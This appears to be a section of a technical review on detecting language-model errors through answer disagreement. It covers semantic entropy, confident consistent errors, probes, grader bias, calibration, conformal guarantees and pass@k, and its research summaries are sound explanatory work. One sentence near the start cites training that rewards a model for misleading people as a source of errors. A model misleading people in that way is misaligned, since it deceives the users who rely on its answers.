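Suppose the model in the invented example also answers a question about Brazil, and says "Rio de Janeiro" all ten times. The answer is wrong, but its entropy is zero. That equals the entropy for France, which adds half a point to the AUROC count, and is lower than the entropy for Japan and Australia, which adds nothing. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 5.5/9, or 0.61.

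Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect errors like this. They list several possible causes, including misconceptions in the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and training that rewards a model for misleading people, and argue that these need separate treatment.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) shows that a system that relies on entropy can miss consistent errors. Small models answered each question five times, and a larger model took over when the entropy of the answers exceeded a threshold. For one pair of models, this raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. But Gemma 3 1B kept giving the same answer to each question. Its entropy stayed near zero on all five sets of questions, although it got between 35% and 60% of them wrong, so the larger model hardly ever took over. Accuracy fell by 3 points on average. Each set had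 only 20 to 50 questions, so a single question could change a result by 2 to 5 points.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew, and that four common types of error detector all struggled to catch them. If better training removes confabulations faster than consistent errors, measuring entropy will catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes. Post-training could have the same effect by making a model repeat one answer where it used to give several.

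### Asking a different model

A model that always says Rio de Janeiro gives no sign of doubt, but another model may say Brasília. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, combine the two kinds of disagreement in a measure called Collaborative Entropy. For $K$ models whose distributions over meanings are $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} H(p_i) + \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

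The first sum is the models' average semantic entropy. In the second, $\bar p$ is the average of the models' distributions, weighted by $w_i$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far each model's distribution is from that average. If one model always answers Rio and the other always answers Brasília, both entropies are zero and both divergences are $\ln 2$, so the total is 0.69 nats.

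With equal weights, the total is the semantic entropy of the average distribution. Pooling equal numbers of answers from each model and calculating the entropy as before would give the same result, but the formula also separates disagreement within models from disagreement between them.

Sun and colleagues tested the measure on 200 trivia questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.687 for the models' average semantic entropy. With only two models, the AUROCs were 0.683 and 0.670. The new measure was no better for choosing which uncertain questions to refuse, with an AURAC of 0.121 compared with 0.123 for average semantic entropy. The results are also inconsistent. Sun and colleagues point out that average semantic entropy and the first part of the formula should be the same number, but they report AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.673 for the two.

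The measure is zero whenever all the models always give the same answer. Sun and colleagues describe this as the ideal state, but the models could all be wrong. This could well happen if they learned the same misconceptions from similar web text.

### Looking inside the model

When answers are short, token probabilities are unlikely to reveal many errors that sampling misses. If ten samples at temperature 1 all return the same string, that string almost certainly has a high probability. With longer answers, a model might repeat an answer and still give its exact wording a low probability, but this may only mean that the model could have phrased the answer differently.

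In practice the results are mixed. Pishehvar and colleagues measured the average surprise per token of an answer from the leading group. On grade-school maths, this measure predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.65. Semantic entropy alone scored 0.87, and combining the two lowered that to 0.85. On invented arithmetic problems, average surprise scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that harder problems lead to longer working with more predictable connecting words, which lowers the average surprise even though the answers are less reliable.

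Mudgal found almost no uncertainty at the level of tokens. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set. In one example, though, a model chose option D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, and five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. The same prompt and settings could not have produced that spread if the next token was certain, so either the conditions differed or token entropy was miscalculated.

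Liang and colleagues describe four places to look for uncertainty, in the order a model computes them: the updates from separate components of the network, the hidden state these add up to, the token probabilities it determines, and the meanings of the answers the tokens make up. Each step discards information, so the hidden state contains more than the answers do. If two questions lead to the same distribution over meanings but the model is right on only one of them, any score based on that distribution will be the same for both, while a score based on the hidden states might differ.

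To see how much information each step discards, they trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. The simplest classifier used features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers and the greedy answer, and each later classifier added information from a step further inside the model. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions and on PopQA, a set of questions about things of varying fame, were as follows.

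| Information available to the classifier | Trivia | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 |
| Meanings and token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 |
| The above and hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| The above and component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 |

For the other two models, adding everything up to and including the hidden states raised the score by less than 0.02 over meanings alone. So the answers already contain most of the usable information about whether they are right. The hidden states helped most with confident errors, which entropy fails to detect, but every classifier did worse as the model's confidence rose. The experiment also supports grouping answers by meaning, because differences in wording between answers with the same meaning were only weakly related to correctness.

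This kind of classifier, called a *probe*, needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies probes to long answers, where repeated sampling is especially compute-intensive. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports better detection of consistent errors with a probe that also uses a second model.

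In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced a different kind of probe, the *semantic entropy probe*, which learns to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this takes a single pass through the model instead of many samples. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the design is meant to reduce computation while keeping the quality of detection. Training the probe doesn't require answers marked right or wrong, since sampling provides the targets. But because the probe predicts entropy, even a perfect one would give a score of zero to a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

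### When several answers are right

"What is the capital of Georgia?" has two right answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. A model may give each answer half the time, in which case the entropy is 0.69 nats even though the model makes no mistakes. The ceiling on accuracy doesn't apply to such questions, because more than one group of answers can be right.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the situation itself, such as the toss of a fair coin, and remains no matter how much someone learns. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information would reduce it. A warning about wrong answers should depend only on epistemic uncertainty.

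The standard way to separate them imagines many versions of a model, each with different parameters $\theta$ that fit the training data. The total uncertainty about an answer $y$ to a question $x$ then has two parts:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first part is the average entropy within each version. The second is the *mutual information* between the answer and the parameters, which measures how much the answer depends on the version. If three versions each name Spain, Mexico and Peru equally often when asked for a Spanish-speaking country, all of the 1.10 nats of entropy is within the versions, so it counts as aleatoric. If one version always answers Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, another always answers Sydney and the third always answers Melbourne, the total is again 1.10 nats, but all of it is between the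 versions, so it counts as epistemic.

The calculation fails with only one model, because the mutual information is then zero and the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric. That includes the 1.09 nats about Australia's capital, even though the capital is a settled fact. Training many versions of a large language model is far too expensive, and even that might not help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites work by Kirsch showing that epistemic uncertainty can collapse in large models that act as implicit ensembles.

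Collaborative Entropy has the same form as this decomposition, but it compares models from different companies instead of different versions of one model. Sun and colleagues label disagreement within models aleatoric and disagreement between models epistemic, but they concede that neither label is exact. A model that lacks knowledge may give varied wrong answers, which increases the disagreement within that model. Differences in style can also increase the disagreement between models.

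Researchers also disagree about whether the distinction suits language models at all. Liang and colleagues describe several critics of the standard definitions. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information is available. Nothing in the Georgia question shows which Georgia the user means, so the uncertainty looks irreducible, but a chatbot can reduce it by asking. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that for systems that interact with people, the usual definitions "directly contradict each other". They propose separating uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the output. A difference between answers can also change category with the level of analysis, as when two answers differ as strings but have the same meaning.

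### Finding out what the question means

A practical alternative is to vary the question. Liang and colleagues describe a method from Hou and colleagues in which a model writes several clarified versions of the question, answers them, and combines the results. If the question is about the capital of Georgia, the versions might specify the country or the US state. If the answers are always Tbilisi for the country and always Atlanta for the state, the original answers varied because the question was ambiguous. If the answers to a clarified version still vary, the model probably lacks the knowledge. The entropy splits as before, except that disagreement between versions now indicates ambiguity instead of ignorance.

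*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement to teach a model when to ask for clarification. Several different models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. An entropy of at least 0.45 suggests that the model should ask. With natural logarithms, the entropy just reaches that threshold when five of six models agree and one gives a different answer.

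Yang and colleagues use entropy along with a separate model that judges whether the request is complete, and another model settles any conflict between the two. Entropy isn't enough because a request can produce varied answers but still be answerable under reasonable assumptions, or produce consistent answers even though essential information is missing. For example, every model might respond to "Recommend some coffee shops" with the same general advice without knowing the city.

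To choose what to ask, the system generates several clarifying questions and simulates the user's reply to each. It then has the original models answer again and picks the question that lowers the entropy most. For a request about coffee shops, asking for the city would probably lower it more than asking about the user's favourite roast. These steps take place while preparing training data, and the finished model decides in a single pass whether to ask.

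Tests of warning signals on ambiguous questions are rare, and their results don't fully agree. Goloburda and colleagues found that all sixteen of their measures got worse when several answers were acceptable. Ilia and Aziz compared 100 ambiguous questions with 100 clear ones from the same collection. The best signal's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.68 for Qwen 7B and from 0.79 to 0.70 for Llama 3B, but it rose slightly for the other two models. Each figure is for the best of seven signals on about 100 answers, so chance could account for much of the difference. Their two sets also contain different questions, whereas Goloburda and colleagues wrote matched versions of each question.

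### Who marks the answers

Every AUROC depends on which answers are marked wrong, and software usually does the marking. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used software to mark the answers. Only 14 of those 61 checked the software against human judgement. The most common method was to use another language model, followed by measuring how many words an answer shares with the answer key.

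Random mistakes by the judge make every signal look less useful, and they lower the scores of the best signals most. Suppose half the answers are right and the judge mislabels a random tenth of all the answers. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.82, while one with a true AUROC of 0.60 would score 0.58.

Systematic mistakes are worse because they can change the ranking of the signals. On trivia with Qwen 7B, plain entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 by human marking, the lowest of the seven signals. Under the least accurate judges, it averaged 0.96 and usually came first. Exact matching can cause such a reversal because it marks long correct answers wrong, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" when the key contains only "Canberra". Long answers also tend to have higher plain entropy because they can vary in more ways, so the signal predicts the judge's mistakes instead of the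 model's. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work by Santilli and colleagues that identified answer length as a bias shared by judges and signals.

Better judges reduced the distortion without removing it. For Llama 8B on trivia, stated confidence scored 0.92 with human marking and an average of 0.81 with the good judges. Judges of similar accuracy could rank the signals quite differently, so high accuracy alone does not show that a judge suits this purpose. Ilia and Aziz recommend marking a modest number of answers by hand and checking whether the judge produces the same ranking of signals. In most of their combinations, only one person marked the answers. Where two did, they agreed less on ambiguous questions than on trivia.

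Even simple grading software can fail without anyone noticing. Pishehvar and colleagues used one program to extract the last sentence of each answer and another to search that sentence for the right name or phrase. When a response said George Rankin was a politician but ended with a sentence about when he served, the software marked it wrong because the last sentence didn't contain the word "politician". In a small trial, searching the full response raised one model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28% and another's from 4% to 12%.

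### Other explanations for a good score

Hard questions produce both more disagreement and more errors, so disagreement may predict errors only because it tracks how hard a question looks. Pishehvar and colleagues tested this while studying when to send a question from Gemma 3 1B to the 12B version. On invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy computed from ten samples per question predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations, which required no sampling, did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83.

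The result held on the grade-school problems from GSM8K. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with only 0.65 for the number of calculation steps in the official solution, even though that number comes from the answer key. A second sample of 150 problems gave 0.86 and 0.62. But the 12B model got only 48% of these problems right, which is surprisingly low, and the software limited all answers to 256 tokens. If the limit cut off some solutions halfway, the last number in each would often be wrong and would vary between samples, which would inflate the AUROC.

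The score also depends on what the signal is used to predict. Sending a question to a larger model helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. On GSM8K, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.87, but predicted both conditions together with an AUROC of only 0.73. The small model can be as uncertain about a problem that neither model can solve as about one that only the large model can solve.

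Even a good signal may not be worth its cost. If the small model answers $k$ times, a fraction $r$ of questions goes to the large model, and one large-model answer costs $\gamma$ times a small one, the system is cheaper than always using the large model only when

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples from the small model and 56% of questions passed on to the large one, the system breaks even only if the large model costs about 23 times as much per answer as the small one. Going by parameter count, it costs about 12 times as much, so the system costs 39% more than always using the large model. With five samples, the AUROC was practically the same, and the system was more accurate and slightly cheaper than the large model alone.

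Pishehvar and colleagues recommend first checking how much a perfect signal could help. On the arithmetic problems, a system that always made the right choice would have beaten the large model by only 2 percentage points, so no signal could have helped much there. On GSM8K, it would have beaten the large model by 9 points.

The researchers also measured how much an AUROC changes by chance. The two arithmetic runs used the same 96 problems and the same models, and their scores of 0.83 and 0.87 differed only because the small model's samples were different. They therefore treat differences of less than 0.04 as noise. In an earlier pilot with 15 problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.93.

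## When an answer's share can be read as a probability of being right

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers by risk. Someone who sees that 60% of the samples name Canberra may also want to know how often an answer with that share is right. The shares are *calibrated* if leading answers with a 60% share are right 60% of the time, and likewise for every other share.

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its leading answer is right on 50 of them. The table gives two invented sets of shares.

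| Questions | Leading answer | Shares, case 1 | Shares, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy ones | Always right | 95% | 50% |
| 50 hard ones | Always wrong | 85% | 50% |

In case 1 every right answer has a larger share than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the shares are poorly calibrated, since the answers with a share of 85% are never right. In case 2 the shares are perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers with a share of 50% are right, but the AUROC is 0.5.

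Researchers usually summarize calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort the questions into bins by share, take the gap between the average share and the fraction of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more questions. The error is 0.45 in case 1 and zero in case 2, so a score can have a low error and still be useless. For this reason, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) also plot accuracy against confidence in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*.

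Case 1 is easier to repair, because anyone with enough labelled questions can learn to read a 95% share as a 100% chance of being right and an 85% share as a zero chance. In case 2, no such conversion can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Calibration in base models

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether shares are calibrated in models that nobody trained for it. They start with a *collapsing function* $B$, which assigns every possible answer $z$ to a question $x$ to one of a finite number of classes. If the classes are meanings, this is the grouping step from earlier sections. The *semantic confidence* is the probability of the most likely class:

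$$c(x) = \max_k \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

In practice, the share used is that of the leading answer. A question counts as right if its leading answer is right, even if many of the samples are wrong.

They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and each prompt included five solved examples. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for maths) after step-by-step reasoning. For full-sentence answers, another language model extracted the short answer and judged which answers matched. They ran more than 650 experiments.

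Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its leading answers have small shares on the questions it tends to get wrong.

### How pretraining could produce calibration

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its *loss*, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the training text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each piece. Suppose that on questions where the leading answer has a share of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss on those questions by scaling down every string in the leading group until the group's share is 60%, and scaling up all other strings to match. The average saving per question would be

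$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any collapsing function, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

They then rely on the conjecture that pretraining has already made every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. Błasiok and colleagues had proved the weaker result that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can do little to improve the best network in a slightly larger family.

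Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. Because it writes one token at a time, it has to begin adjusting with the first. In the example, the odds of the leading answer have to fall from 7:3 to 6:4, which means multiplying them by 0.64. The new probability of each token is then proportional to

$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl(1 - 0.36\,g\bigr)$$

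where $g$ is the probability that an answer continuing from that token will end up in the leading group. If the leading answer is Canberra, the opening word "Canberra" loses a seventh of its probability and "Sydney" gains a third. The opening "It" keeps its probability if 70% of the answers that begin with it go on to name Canberra, and the adjustment happens later in the sentence.

The model therefore needs an estimate of $g$ at every point, including before the first word. This requires only an estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer, not knowledge of which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment if these estimates were available. Their proof shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it, so this link is also partly conjecture.

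### What post-training and reasoning change

The explanation predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, and the experiments confirmed this. The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards preferred outputs, because such training does not minimise the same loss. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because their shares were too high.

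The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained further on example responses, and a version given that same training followed by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The first two were trained only to minimise the prediction loss, and they were better calibrated than the third. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers one model family at one size, and direct preference optimisation is only one of the methods developers use.

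Step-by-step reasoning should also disrupt calibration, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On maths problems, base models were calibrated when they answered at once, but their shares were too low when they reasoned first. If 60% of the chains of reasoning reach the right total and the rest reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its share is only 60%. When this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and the average share is far lower. When post-trained models reasoned first, their shares were too low on grade-school problems and too high on harder ones.

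To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. They did this on grade-school maths for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three answer styles. Calibration was worst where the add-on predicted badly, mainly when the model reasoned step by step. Most of this evidence therefore comes from comparing step-by-step reasoning with direct answers in a single model family.

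The explanation also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions may make a false answer more probable than the true one.

A perfectly calibrated model would make no consistent errors, because every answer with a share of 100% would be right. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma 3 1B had near-zero entropy but was often wrong, so it was clearly far from calibrated.

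### Tests on chatbots and reasoning models

Current chatbots are post-trained, and many reason before answering, so the theory does not predict that their answers' shares are calibrated, though it doesn't rule this out. Tests from 2026 gave conflicting results.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses results from 53 participants on a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

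| Model and prompt | Average share of leading answer | Leading answer right | Calibration error | Wrong when share is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain prompt | 80% | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

The larger model agreed with itself more often but was no more accurate. Reasoning improved calibration here, mostly by making more of the leading answers correct. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with dated model versions, and GPT-4.1 again had an average share of 89% and an accuracy of 48%. Some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which would not affect open-ended questions.

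Müller and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the share of agreeing answers. Across 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and maths questions, with ten samples per prompt, that share was well calibrated for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even when responses ran to thousands of tokens. By contrast, stated confidence was mostly high whether or not the answer was right, and instruction tuning often pushed nearly all the token probability onto one option.

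Part of the disagreement may come from what the shares measure. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. Many of those judgements could be easy, because most options are wrong. They also summarise calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if accuracy were 20 points below confidence in every bin. Their calibration plots would show such a gap, and their arithmetic questions had no options, so these objections don't explain the whole result.

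Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also changed which problems the models got wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The chance still rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems.

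But reasoning also made errors rarer. The fraction of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Whether a high share becomes more or less trustworthy depends on both effects. Suppose reasoning cuts a model's errors from 40 to 15 per 100 questions, while the fraction of errors with a high share rises from a quarter to a half. If all its right answers have high shares, the accuracy of high-share answers rises from 86% to 92%. But a low share now identifies only half of the errors, down from three quarters.

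Reasoning can also reverse the relationship between a token's probability and correctness. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that the training method also affects when confidence is informative. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. After distillation, which trains a model to imitate another, confidence was useful early on but could later be misleading.

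None of these studies covers the strongest current models. If such a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, we don't know how likely that answer is to be right until someone tests the model on labelled questions of the relevant kind.

### Correcting the shares

Temperature is the simplest thing to change. At temperature 0 almost every share is 100%, so a model can't be calibrated at every temperature. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their shares were badly calibrated on two sets of factual questions at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, which earlier work on semantic entropy had used. Fitting one temperature per model on labelled examples improved calibration and worked better than more complicated corrections.

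Calibration also improved with more samples, up to about ten. One likely reason is that small samples exaggerate the top answer's share. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the one that appears more often in a sample has an average share of 62% in ten samples and 56% in fifty.

Another option is to keep the answers as they are and convert their shares into calibrated probabilities. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing and treats the total as a measurement that needs calibrating on separate data. In one of Dixon's examples, a model gives 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". The two phrases mean the same thing, so their combined share is 60%, but the calibrated probability that the case is urgent might be 51%. Rewording the prompt can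 change the 60% even when the patient's condition is the same, so the conversion has to be tested on other wordings too.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, change the model instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning for factual questions gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, so a model loses nothing by repeating the same mistake. Yu and colleagues add a second reward for each answer $j$:

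$$Q_j\,a_j + (1-Q_j)(1-a_j)$$

Here $Q_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a_j$ is the fraction of the other samples that match that answer. In the Australia example, each Canberra answer matches five of the other nine and gets a reward of 0.56. Each Sydney answer gets 0.89, and the lone Melbourne answer gets 1. By itself, this reward would favour unusual mistakes over right answers. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary reward of 1 for being right and give the new reward less weight early in training.

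The table shows average calibration errors on four sets of questions.

| Model family | Before training | Ordinary reward | With agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Calibration also improved on three sets of questions that the models had not trained on. But accuracy was sometimes lower than under the ordinary reward. On test questions from the training dataset, for example, the Llama model got 27% right instead of 31%. The ordinary reward hardly changed calibration in this experiment, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration much worse.

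These figures are not directly comparable with those for leading shares, because Yu and colleagues define confidence as $e^{-SE}$, where $SE$ is the semantic entropy. In the Australia example, this confidence is 0.34, while Canberra's share is 0.6. The two measures are equal only when all the observed answers have the same share, so in general they can't both be calibrated.

### From a score to an error rate

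Someone running a question-answering service may care less about exact probabilities than about keeping errors below a limit. *Conformal prediction* uses labelled questions to choose a cutoff that does this. The basic version returns a set of answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers and sample the model's answers to each.
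2. Record the share of the right answer on each question.
3. Rank these shares from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cutoff.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose share is at least the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 15%, the set for the Australia question contains Canberra and Sydney. The guarantee works because the right answer to the new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated shares, but poor ones lead to larger sets. If the right answer never appears in the samples for ten or more of the 99 questions, the cutoff is zero and the set must include every possible answer, even those the model never gave.

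A chatbot usually has to give one answer or decline, so it needs a limit on the error rate among the answers it gives. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes an existing method, COIN, that picks an uncertainty threshold using an upper confidence bound on that error rate. If 200 labelled answers pass the threshold and six are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but a 95% upper bound is just under 6%, so the threshold would meet a limit of 6% but not 5%.

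*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) applies a conformal cutoff to a version of semantic entropy. Its example is a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital nine times in ten. The normalised entropy is 0.55, below the cutoff of 0.58, so without further adjustment the system would answer "Sydney". The method raises this score when the groups of answers look unreliable, for example because the leading group is loose. Here the score rises to 0.62 and the system declines to answer. But the adjustment multiplies the odds $u/(1-u)$ of the original score $u$, so it would have no effect if all ten answers formed a single Sydney group, because the score would be zero and would stay there.

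### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal methods assume that the labelled questions and the future ones are *exchangeable*, as if someone had shuffled them together before setting some aside. So labelled trivia questions can't provide a guarantee for medical ones. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that a change in the mix of questions can make some conformal methods fail catastrophically, even if the right answer to each question stays the same.

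The guarantee can also fail when only the context changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates models while they answer alone, then shows them other models' answers. When those answers were unanimous and wrong, the prediction sets contained the right answer 74% of the time instead of the guaranteed 90%. The cutoff also needs recalibrating when the model version or temperature changes.

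Users also have to choose the error limit before they see the scores. Someone who sets a limit of 10%, notices that the same answers would have passed at 1%, and then reports 1% no longer has a valid guarantee. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, offer scores that allow a later choice. If $\alpha$ is the limit the user ends up choosing, their method guarantees that

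$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{error}}{\alpha}\right] \le 1$$

where "error" is 1 if a wrong answer passes and 0 otherwise. An error at a limit of 1% counts as 100, and one at 10% counts as 10, so a user can't keep claiming stricter limits without making correspondingly fewer errors. This is a limit on an average too. It does not mean that errors stay below 1% on the occasions when the user picks 1%.

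Even when all the assumptions hold, a 90% guarantee does not give each answer a 90% chance of being right. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that the rate can be higher than promised on easy questions and lower on hard ones. For example, if 80% of the questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, the overall rate is still 90% when the sets for hard questions contain it only 54% of the time. An exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible with a finite number of labelled examples without strong assumptions. Calibrated shares have the same limitation, since answers with a 70% share can be right 70% of the time overall but far less often on one subject.

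## What the distribution shows about knowledge

In the invented test on capitals, a model named Istanbul as the capital of Turkey six times out of ten, Ankara three times and Izmir once. No single answer can show whether the model knows the capital, because "it knows the capital" can mean at least four things. In the table, the three shares are assumed to be the true probabilities.

| Claim | Measure | Result for Turkey |
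|---|---|---|
| It usually gives the right answer | Average accuracy | 30% |
| | Majority vote | Wrong |
| It sometimes gives the right answer | At least one right in ten | 97% |
| It gives the right answer every time | Ten right in ten | 0.0006% |
| It recognises the right answer without giving it | Ranking right answers above wrong ones | Needs a different test |

### Usually, sometimes and every time

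A one-answer benchmark estimates average accuracy, the share of right answers. *Majority vote*, also called self-consistency, reports the most common answer. With enough samples, the result depends only on which answer has the largest share. Ankara, the right answer, loses to Istanbul here with a 30% share, but it would win with the same share if the wrong answers were split evenly among seven cities. Voting can therefore turn an accuracy of 30% into either 0% or 100%.

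If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right is known as *pass@k*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each of $k$ independent tries is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is right is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all are right is $p^k$. Faghih and colleagues used the same two formulas for rewordings. With $p = 0.3$ and ten tries, the chance of at least one right answer is 97%, and the chance that all ten are right is about six in a million. A company could advertise the first figure and a critic could quote the second for the same model.

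In practice $p$ is unknown. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the standard estimate of pass@k is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers from the $n$ collected that contain no right answer. The ten answers about Turkey make 45 pairs. Of these, 21 lack Ankara and the other 24 include it, so the estimate for two tries is 24/45, or 53%. $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ estimates the chance that all $k$ answers are right. Three of the 45 pairs contain Ankara twice, which gives 7%.

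Putting the observed share $c/n$ into the first formula gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose a model is right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and someone draws two answers. The observed share is 0, one half or 1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. For these shares, the first formula gives 0%, 75% and 100%, a weighted average of 62.5%. The standard estimate gives 0%, 100% and 100%, a weighted average of 75%. The standard estimate is right on average but very noisy when $n$ equals $k$, so it helps to draw many more than $k$ answers.

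### Lucky guesses

Pass@k rewards guessing, so a program can score well without knowing the answers. Guessing by coin flip gives the right answer to a true-or-false question at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. There are only about 200 national capitals, so a program that picked one at random on each try would name the right one within 256 tries on 72% of questions.

Even when the right answer isn't a guess, someone has to find it among the wrong ones. This is easy for a program with good tests or a proof that software can check, since the user can keep sampling until something passes. A user who asks for the capital of Turkey and gets Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir has no such check, and a vote would pick Istanbul. Pass@k still counts the question as solved, because the researcher has the answer key.

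### Recognising an answer without giving it

A model might almost never write "Ankara" and still rate it above "Istanbul" when it processes both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by this kind of ranking. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question, in all their phrasings, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A score $S$, computed from the model, rates each answer. The model's knowledge is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

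$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(w)]$$

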